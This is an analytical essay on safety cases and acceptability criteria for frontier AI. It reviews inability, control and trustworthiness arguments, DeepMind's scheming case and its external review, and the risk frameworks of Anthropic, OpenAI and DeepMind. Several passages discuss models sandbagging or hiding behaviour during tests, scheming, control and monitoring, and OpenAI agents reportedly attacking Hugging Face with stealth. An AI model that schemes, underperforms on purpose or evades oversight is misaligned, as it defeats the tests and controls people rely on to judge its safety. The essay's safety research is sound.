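Searching for hazards is also compatible with writing a safety case. The other-routes claim in the invented release decision depends on such a search. Ibrahim Habli and two colleagues at the University of York, in *Safety Cases*, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but reject some other criticisms because they assume that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. (The Nimrod's came decades after that.)

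Supporters of safety cases have proposed several protections against this bias. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team argue for the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Gohar and colleagues quote, Rushby and colleagues say that a systematic search for defeaters "may be an effective way" to counteract the bias. Success is uncertain because the analysts doing the search can be biased too. Gohar and colleagues add that the search can become superficial without a systematic process.

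Even two careful reviewers may not be enough to find all the fallacies in a safety case. In the third of Greenwell and colleagues' cases, reviewer A found 10 fallacies and reviewer B found 8, including 4 of A's 10. If B also found 40% of all the fallacies, there were about 20 in total, and the two reviewers together missed about six. This rough estimate is probably too low, because some fallacies are easier to spot than others and both reviewers will tend to find the easy ones.

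A regulator could at least require reviewers to list every unresolved hazard before approving a case. QinetiQ's staff would have had to open the reports to do that.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little evidence for or against the value of safety cases, and Habli and his colleagues call the evidence in favor poor. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill carried out the main study for NASA and published it in 2017. It relied on existing literature, little of which was systematic, and on interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. There are also reports of successful large projects, but Habli and his colleagues regard them as little more than detailed anecdotes.

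The NASA study identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, a broader term that covers safety cases. These include claims that assurance cases organise information better than conventional methods, allocate responsibility better and offer a more efficient route to certification. Another is that they succeed "where suitable", which is almost impossible to refute, because a supporter can always say that an assurance case wasn't suitable where it failed. In the Nimrod safety case, each of the three organisations failed to do its part and the work still passed. This is a counterexample to any general claim about responsibility, but one bad case doesn't show what usually happens.

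A fair test would compare safety cases with another way of spending the same money, such as following a detailed industry standard like the aviation guidelines for software. Rushby wrote in 2015 that no investigator had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, although some had traced incidents to faulty requirements for it. He doubts how far this impressive record applies to new kinds of system.

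Researchers can't easily run such a comparison. Companies seldom publish their safety cases or share data, and they won't pay to develop a system twice to compare two methods of assurance. If researchers compare different systems instead, any difference in safety may be due to the technology or the staff.

Disasters are also too rare to show whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one disaster every 20 years on average, and safety cases would halve that rate. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is about 37% if safety cases do nothing and 61% if they work. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore multiply the odds that they work by only about 1.6, and the industry may have changed in many other ways during that time.

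Habli and his colleagues recommend research on how safety cases affect the way engineers work. Researchers could study, for example, whether writing a safety case helps engineers understand their system. If the benefit comes from engineers writing the case themselves, a company that hires consultants or automates the writing may lose most of that benefit, even if the argument is valid.

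## Safety cases written for AI models, 2024 to 2026

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024, although there was little evidence that safety cases had made other systems safer. Developers were already testing frontier models for dangerous abilities and releasing them if the results looked reassuring. They seldom explained why those results meant a model was safe enough, which a safety case would require them to do.

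### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe a safety case for AI as a rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if a developer deploys it in a particular setting for a particular period. They sort the possible arguments into four kinds, which they compare to reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant. The model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it.
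- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The model could not cause a catastrophe given measures such as monitoring.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber does not steal. The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** the head of the security service says that the diamond is safe. A credible AI adviser judges that the model is safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. Tests of dangerous abilities can support a strong inability argument today, but a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of those abilities, so developers could no longer use that argument. They rated sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use each one, how much confidence it could give and how capable a model it could cover, and none got full marks on all three.

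They suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during the deployment period. For a one-year deployment, that is 10,000 times the ceiling in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, although both figures concern events that kill at least about 1,000 people. Neither figure is a proposal, but the gap shows how much a developer's conclusion could depend on a number that does not come from testing.

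Buhl and colleagues also say that the developer should write a safety case before a major decision and have someone inside or outside the company review it before it goes to the decision-makers. Most large developers have a safety framework, a company policy that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions each one requires. Buhl and colleagues say a safety case must show that the developer followed its framework and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

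### An inability argument, step by step

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, develop an inability argument about cyberattacks. Their main example is whether a model could help a technical person with no security expertise match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Because testers can't try this on a real power grid, they use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system.

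In simplified form, the argument runs:

1. **Threat premise:** the model poses an unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattack only if it can raise a non-expert to apprentice level at this work.
2. **Proxy premise:** if it could do that in the real world, it could also raise a non-expert to an apprentice's score on the exercises.
3. **Elicitation premise:** if it could do that on the exercises, the testers would have seen it happen.
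4. **Result:** the testers did not see it happen.
5. **Conclusion:** the model does not pose an unacceptable risk of conventional cyberattack.

The argument is valid. The result and the elicitation premise imply that the model can't do it on the exercises. The proxy premise then implies that the model can't do it in the real world either, and the conclusion follows from the threat premise.

The proxy premise links test results to real ability. A developer could support it by asking experts whether the tests resemble the steps of a real attack, and by measuring how non-experts and apprentices score without the model. Goemans and colleagues admit that volunteers in such an experiment may lack a real attacker's motives and constraints. They list two defeaters: evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, and separate scores might not show what the model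 can do when it combines its skills.

The elicitation premise fails if an attacker can get better performance from the model than the testers did. A state might train the model further on a private collection of software vulnerabilities. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do this. One precaution is to train the model on human demonstrations of the task and see whether it still fails. Clymer and colleagues regard failure after such training as strong evidence that the model can't do the task, but say that researchers don't yet understand well when the method works.

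A developer can also leave a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the task. This protects against small errors in either premise, but it doesn't help if the exercises measure the wrong ability.

The threat premise depends on the developer having identified the easiest route to serious harm. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't carry out the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This inference is weaker for AI models than for people, because models often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard.

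Even if every premise is true, the conclusion covers only familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, there may be nothing to test in advance, so the template's inability case relies partly on the developer's promise to monitor the model after release, revise the safety case if the threat changes, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues note that harm might arrive faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published the model for anyone to copy can't withdraw it at all.

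The template also does not define "unacceptable" risk. Goemans and colleagues assume someone else has already set the acceptable level, taking the benefits of AI into account. They avoid a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet reliably check a frontier model against one. A board that received such a case would still have to find out what "unacceptable" meant before it could deduce anything about release.

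### Google DeepMind's case about scheming

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, and its deployment inside the company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out its argument, which comes down to this:

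- **Necessity premise:** to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- **Inability premise:** Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- **Conclusion:** Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

This argument is also valid, and its conclusion holds even if one of the two findings is wrong, because the model need only lack one of the two abilities. But both findings come from the same kind of test, so both could be wrong if the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

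Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months. They worked from public documents, except that DeepMind staff clarified the main claim before the project began and were able to comment on a draft. The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then used Assurance 2.0 to check the case's logic, mapped ways the model might cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases against relying on the argument. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the team's favourable verdict on that method is not independent.

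The case left several basic terms undefined. The reviewers supplied their own definition of "severe harm" as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They couldn't tell whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also challenged the necessity premise, which DeepMind had supported partly by claiming that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They cited two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of unintended orders within 45 minutes. Neither accident required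 stealth. The CrowdStrike crash is a strong counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm.

On the inability premise, the reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tasks of this kind, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. The second claim also depends on the proxy premise. The reviewers gave these judgements in words because they thought the probabilities behind any score would be too subjective. The two who did this work found the exercise valuable but said its outputs were "not directly useful".

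DeepMind itself listed important defeaters but still expected the case to hold for the near future. It did not estimate the residual risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. The reviewers thought that nobody can accept a residual risk while defeaters remain unaddressed.

### Did DeepMind use it to decide?

The reviewers also read DeepMind's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short public document about the model. They still couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in its deployment decision or had written it only as exploratory research.

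Most of the gaps in the case are what one would expect of an early attempt if DeepMind wrote it as research, but they are much more serious if DeepMind relied on it to decide whether to deploy. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision and, using a technique from Leveson, deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They also called the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and said its shortcomings reflected the state of the field.

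Outsiders also can't reconstruct the last step of the decision. They can inspect the premises about stealth and awareness but don't know whether a successful case was necessary for deployment, sufficient for it, or neither. The reviewers therefore recommend that every safety case include an explicit statement of the decisions it is meant to support.

### The criticism from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, object more broadly in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers start what they call "alignment safety cases" too late. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence. AI researchers instead tend to examine a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because they have found nothing wrong.

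*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit of starting a safety case earlier. Researchers training a model to recommend drug doses for patients with sepsis had identified sudden changes in the dose of one drug as a hazard. The first version recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for doctors treating the same patients. The researchers changed the information the model received and penalised large changes during training, which cut the figure to 8%. A safety case written after training could have reported the 35%, but the researchers would have had to retrain the model to reduce it.

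Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI researchers recommend safety cases because other industries use them. They argue that researchers who don't adopt those industries' methods can't rely on the record of safety cases there. This is a fair point, though that record is somewhat weak evidence.

In the cyberattack template, Goemans and colleagues place evidence directly under the claim about new kinds of attack, with no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues say this misses a core purpose of a safety case. The missing argument would have to explain why monitoring and an emergency plan are enough to keep the risk acceptable, and the template's own defeaters give reasons to doubt that they are.

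Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues want independent experts to argue against deployment, so that a regulator hears both sides as a court would. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This history doesn't show that an opposing case is useless, and the counter-cases against DeepMind's argument are some evidence that it can help.

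They also recommend ALARP for risks that might include human extinction. They observe that the severity of such a harm seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate a risk assessment, and they think ALARP eases this problem. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, any precaution that makes it less likely has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to that. The developer would first have to give extinction a finite value, and much of the decision would then depend on that value.

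### A wider case, and the defence of a narrow one

The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") is the York engineers' design for a safety case with a wider scope. The top level is an ethical argument that everyone affected gets a fair share of the benefits, the tolerable risks and the limits on their autonomy. The second level is an argument about the whole system in its setting, such as a hospital ward with its staff and procedures. The third level contains arguments about individual AI models, including a reworked version of the scheme by Clymer and colleagues.

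The BIG argument brings into the safety case many of the value judgements that Buhl and Goemans leave to others. For instance, the case must show that no group bears only risks while others get the benefits, which would make it harder for a board to overlook people in that position. But the BIG argument has no rule for settling conflicts between, say, safety and autonomy. Habli and colleagues suggest justifying such trade-offs through reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. This is closer to weighing than to deduction, and the company's own staff may be doing it.

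Narrower cases have a practical defence. Before the York criticism appeared, Goemans and colleagues had already conceded that a comprehensive safety case for a frontier model did not seem feasible. They offer their template as a building block for one. They think even an imperfect case makes reasoning more rigorous and shows people exactly where they disagree. They focus on inability because it is the simplest and best understood argument, and they expect safety cases for more capable systems to also inform training decisions.

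The York engineers accept part of this. Habli and colleagues call the work on frontier models "significant and essential", and agree that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. Both sides can therefore agree that a narrow case may support one claim within a wider case. A narrow case can mislead, however, if its claim is broader than its argument. According to the external reviewers, DeepMind's main claim was about severe harm in general, but its argument seemed to cover only harm from misaligned goals. A board that read only the claim could easily think the case had ruled out harm from misuse or simple mistakes.

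### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that this may no longer hold, because companies are working faster and increasingly use AI to write their documents. Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the review of DeepMind's case. Their new proposal is that decision-makers should show they understand four things:

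- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe to deploy.
- **The system in context:** what the system consists of and where it will operate.
- **The decision:** what it is for and what follows if it is wrong.
- **The choice of frame:** why they are making this decision and not an alternative.

The other three matter only if the frame is well chosen, since someone can understand them perfectly and still answer the wrong question. Fischhoff and his colleagues made a similar point in 1981 about who chooses the options.

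Decision-makers would have to show that they can reason about each of these, explain it, predict how the case would respond to changes, challenge it and revise it. In one proposed test, they defend the case without AI assistance. In another, they respond to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a flaw. They could rely on experts for parts they can't follow, provided they say so and justify their trust. They would also have to list what they don't understand and state whether the decision depends on it. The managers who signed off the Nimrod safety case had not read the reports carefully, so they would have struggled to complete such a list honestly.

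The team tried the method on two scenarios over twelve weeks. In the main one, members played the staff of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive wants to use a coding assistant based on Gemini 2.5. The team first looked at whether RobotCorp could reuse DeepMind's safety case. It was little help, partly because it relied on oversight inside Google that a customer buying the model doesn't get. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues argue that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case. The size of the harm was also a problem, because RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million, far less than the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

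The team narrowed the proposed use to product development, added controls, and finally changed the company's decision from whether to deploy the assistant to whether to keep investing in controls and evidence. The team's main claim still contained a target of 1 in 10,000 that nobody had derived from anything.

The other scenario was the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial superintelligence. The team only sketched how the method might apply to this argument. There was no particular system to describe, and the evidence was mostly indirect.

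Barrett and colleagues report that the method improved the RobotCorp case and made team members admit gaps in their own understanding. But nobody took the tests of understanding that the team had devised, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has only rehearsed it. Barrett and colleagues also leave open what should count when a chief executive relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

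### Can developers write rigorous cases in time?

Some researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, thinks the approach has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk that engineers collect throughout development. This is a good answer if the developer began the case early, but it implies that a developer whose model is already trained and due for release next month is too late.

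Review also takes time. The external team needed four person-months for one round on a single published case, and left open whether a faster cycle was possible under commercial pressure. The hours alone don't seem prohibitive, since six people working full-time could have done the same work in about 13 working days. But they would then have had to wait for the developer to supply the missing definitions and evidence, and some of that evidence may require research that nobody has done.

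Delay also makes developers more likely to need the harder arguments. Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers would then need to rely on arguments about control or trustworthiness. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the main arguments for trustworthiness would probably require fundamental research advances.

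Whether a rigorous safety case can be ready in time depends partly on who sets the launch date. If the developer treats the date as fixed, the case has to rely on whatever evidence exists by then. Buhl and colleagues recommend presuming that the system is unsafe until the case is convincing, so a developer without a convincing case has to delay the release or limit it. RobotCorp's team in effect delayed its launch when it stopped asking for permission to deploy and asked for money to build better controls.

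## Acceptability criteria for frontier AI in company frameworks and law, 2023 to 2026

A safety case needs an acceptability criterion, but the people who write cases for AI models, such as Goemans and colleagues, have mostly left others to set it. Developers' safety frameworks are the obvious place to look for one. Anthropic released the first version of its framework in September 2023. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had frameworks, and California and the European Union had begun to base legal duties on them.

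### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to state a limit. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much, like the ceiling in the invented release decision. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a known weapon, that would lead the developer to consider it too dangerous to release without more safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

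The invented safety case shows how a developer might get from one to the other. The ceiling was a yearly chance of one in ten million, and routes other than biological weapons used up 2 in 100 million of it. That leaves 8 in 100 million for the 40 people who might try to make such a weapon. The developer can work out how dangerous the model's help may be:

- **Without safeguards:** 8 in 100 million / 40 = 1 in 500 million for each person
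- **With safeguards that fewer than 1 in 500 people get past:** 500 × 1 in 500 million = 1 in a million for each person who gets help

The first figure marks where the developer needs safeguards, and the second marks where those safeguards are no longer enough. Nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 500 million, so the developer has to replace it with something testers can observe, such as whether amateurs complete certain laboratory tasks with the model's help.

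A capability threshold therefore also depends on the premise that the risk stays acceptable when a model below the threshold is released in this way. That premise can become false even if the model doesn't change. If 400 people tried instead of 40, the risk would be ten times as high, and both thresholds would have to fall to a tenth of their old values. If a company publishes only the capability threshold, outsiders can't know how many attackers it assumed, so they can't tell when the threshold is out of date.

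### Anthropic's rule and its replacement

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained an unusually explicit decision rule. Anthropic could deploy a model if either of two conditions held:

1. The model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds.
2. The model had passed a threshold, but Anthropic had put a stricter set of safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment to confirm that it needed no more.

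A board could apply this rule by deduction. Informed readers could easily disagree about whether the first condition is met, because "sufficiently far" has no number attached. They would probably agree more often about the second, which largely concerns whether the company has done certain things. The second condition also assumes that the listed safeguards are enough for any model, however far it is past the threshold, unless the follow-up assessment shows they are inadequate.

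Anthropic replaced this approach in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and published Risk Reports with external review, and an appendix lists commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, keeps that structure. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards.

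The Risk Reports contain arguments about how large the risk is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that severe and pervasive misalignment, where a model pursues unintended goals across many situations, is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. In four supporting claims, the rating is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker reasons can support a stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail together. Even a reader who accepts every claim also needs a premise about how unlikely undetected misalignment must be before concluding anything about deployment.

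Anthropic has also updated its thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to the August report. A threshold restrains a board less if the company can move it when a model gets close to it, though a company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more.

### "Sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it may create new kinds of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Before deployment, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and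 one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

OpenAI's criterion combines a capability threshold with a judgement about safeguards. The threshold can be hard to apply. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose that 12 of 100 novices complete a relevant laboratory task with the model and 7 of 100 complete it with the older tools. One reader might call the five extra successes meaningful because the possible harm is so great, while another might reply that a gap this size could easily be chance.

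The threshold for Critical self-improvement is more exact. A model meets one version of it if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Two people with access to the company's records would probably agree on whether this had happened. But OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the models will have been speeding up research for months before anyone can confirm it. The alternative test, whether the model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", could give an earlier warning but leaves more to judgement.

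For a model that reaches High, OpenAI lists the ways severe harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each, and sets a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard. Its staff might claim, for example, that users can't get past the model's refusals, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. These claims could appear in a safety case. OpenAI doesn't state how much remaining risk is acceptable once the safeguards meet their minimums. An internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The company's leadership, overseen by a board committee, then accepts or rejects the recommendation.

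*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". In the invented release decision, two members of the advisory group could disagree about how much testing is enough and both say they were applying OpenAI's wording. One might be satisfied with 1,000 failed attempts to get past the safeguards, while the other might ask for about 450,000, the number needed to support the developer's claim about attackers who try 300 times each.

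The framework's rule for Critical capabilities is much less flexible. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Readers can apply this rule without judging how large the risk is, but OpenAI writes the standard and so controls how long the halt lasts. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, placed a model at that level for the first time. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

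Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure. The September 2025 version defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body decides whether the case is good enough. Two readers could agree that a model had reached a level and still disagree about whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

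### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would therefore count as a catastrophe under this framework but fall far short of severe harm in the *Preparedness Framework*.

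Under this second framework, OpenAI may deploy a model if the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, with a safety margin. If the risk exceeds those levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless it adds measures that sufficiently minimise the risk. Applying this rule requires a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI does not specify an acceptable level. It describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model, without saying which combinations of tier and safeguards are acceptable. It calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and sets no tiers for harmful manipulation of people.

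OpenAI is clearer about how to treat doubtful evidence. It treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later get more out of it. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. This policy accepts some false alarms to avoid missing a real danger, which is the sort of choice Rudner thought scientists make whenever they accept a hypothesis. OpenAI also commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A reviewer could use these conditions as Bloomfield and Rushby use defeaters.

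| Framework | What calls for safeguards | What permits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, earlier policy | A capability threshold | Enough distance from the threshold, or the required safeguards and a follow-up assessment |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | A High or Critical capability | A judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI, Governance | Risk tiers and other evidence | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
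| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A critical capability level | A judgement that the safety case is adequate |

None of these rules includes a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI later wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an aspiration. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access", so they must still decide what counts as sufficient.

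### Criteria that depend on competitors

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

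Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions, because the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are better protected from this influence because OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021. A dangerous release by a rival could lower the safeguards that OpenAI requires, but it wouldn't change whether OpenAI's own model is rated "High".

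The figures from the invented release illustrate the case for counting only added risk. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and all 40 would-be attackers can get its help. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the total yearly chance is 40 in a million, or 400 times the board's ceiling. The developer's own model might add almost nothing to that risk, even with weak safeguards, because the attackers already have what they need. If the developer withheld it, patients would lose the faster medical research and nobody would be noticeably safer.

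The rival can use the same argument, however. Once both models are available, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would make almost no difference, even though the public would be much safer without either. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself.

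Another problem is that small increases compound. If ten developers in turn each raise the existing risk by 5%, the risk ends up 63% higher, and each could claim that its own increase was not meaningful. OpenAI's last condition limits this, because a developer that obeys it can never have the weakest safeguards in the industry, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may relax theirs.

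The two sides disagree about values as much as about facts. People who think a developer must not make matters worse will count added risk, while those who think, as the board does, that no developer may impose more than a certain risk on the public won't accept the rival's conduct as an excuse. An added-risk test may be reasonable for a developer deciding how to respond to a release it couldn't prevent. It is a poor basis for a standard that every developer will use, because the acceptable level of risk would then shift with what other developers release.

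According to Semafor, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, version 3 of its policy no longer commits it to pause. One argument for this is that if a fairly careful company stops while others continue, less careful ones may end up building the most powerful models. But a company's lead doesn't measure how dangerous its model is. If several companies are close together, none has a significant lead, so none has to pause, even if all of them would prefer that everybody did. Anthropic's policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry, but these could solve the problem only if other companies follow them.

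Nathan Calvin of the AI advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't provide enough assurance about risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of the company's sacrifices, including delaying a model called Mythos and filtering biological information aggressively. The reply is some evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but outsiders can't use it to predict when the company will do so again, as they could with the old commitment.

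### Twelve frameworks compared

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a good framework should begin with a risk tolerance, the maximum risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. It should then pair measurable signs of danger with measurable requirements for safeguards, and use risk modelling to explain why meeting each requirement keeps the risk within the tolerance. If the company can't meet a requirement, it should pause. Such a framework would supply the premise that connects a capability threshold to harm.

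Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%, with a median of 18%. (Anthropic's score predates version 3.) Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54% overall, 75% for governance, and 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore learn a lot from each other about governance, but much less about how to set an acceptable level of risk.

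Rules about when to stop were often weak as well. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but that outsiders find an unstated tolerance much harder to examine. They also warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

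The scores need some caution because they measure whether a commitment appears in a framework, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The scoring also involves judgement, and Campos, one of the scorers, co-wrote the earlier proposal that the criteria come from. A company could reasonably object that a numerical tolerance is of little use until someone can estimate the risk well enough to compare the two. But a company could already fix vague wording about who may stop a release, since that doesn't depend on estimating risks.

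*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, April 2026) reviews the wider literature. It places the choice of acceptability criteria in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses particular risks, which has the same advantage as publishing a ceiling before testing begins. The review treats determining whether a risk is acceptable and deciding on deployment as separate topics, each with its own open problems. It sorts the problems by whether scientists lack agreement, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or organisations have failed to carry out what is already agreed, and it deliberately proposes no solutions.

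Ziosi and colleagues explain that two established standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company that follows the first may include benefits such as faster medical research in its risk assessment. Under the second, it has to consider those benefits openly in a later step, when it decides whether the harm is worth accepting. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition. This makes the reasoning easier to check, because readers can see the estimate of harm before anyone weighs benefits against it.

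### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires a developer to determine whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then compares the model with those tiers, allows for a safety margin, and explains why the result means the risks are acceptable. It may go ahead with the model only if the risks are acceptable.

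The Code therefore sets a decision rule but lets the developer propose the acceptable level of risk. The developer must still justify its criteria to the regulator, and the European Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Even so, two developers could justify different levels for equally capable models.

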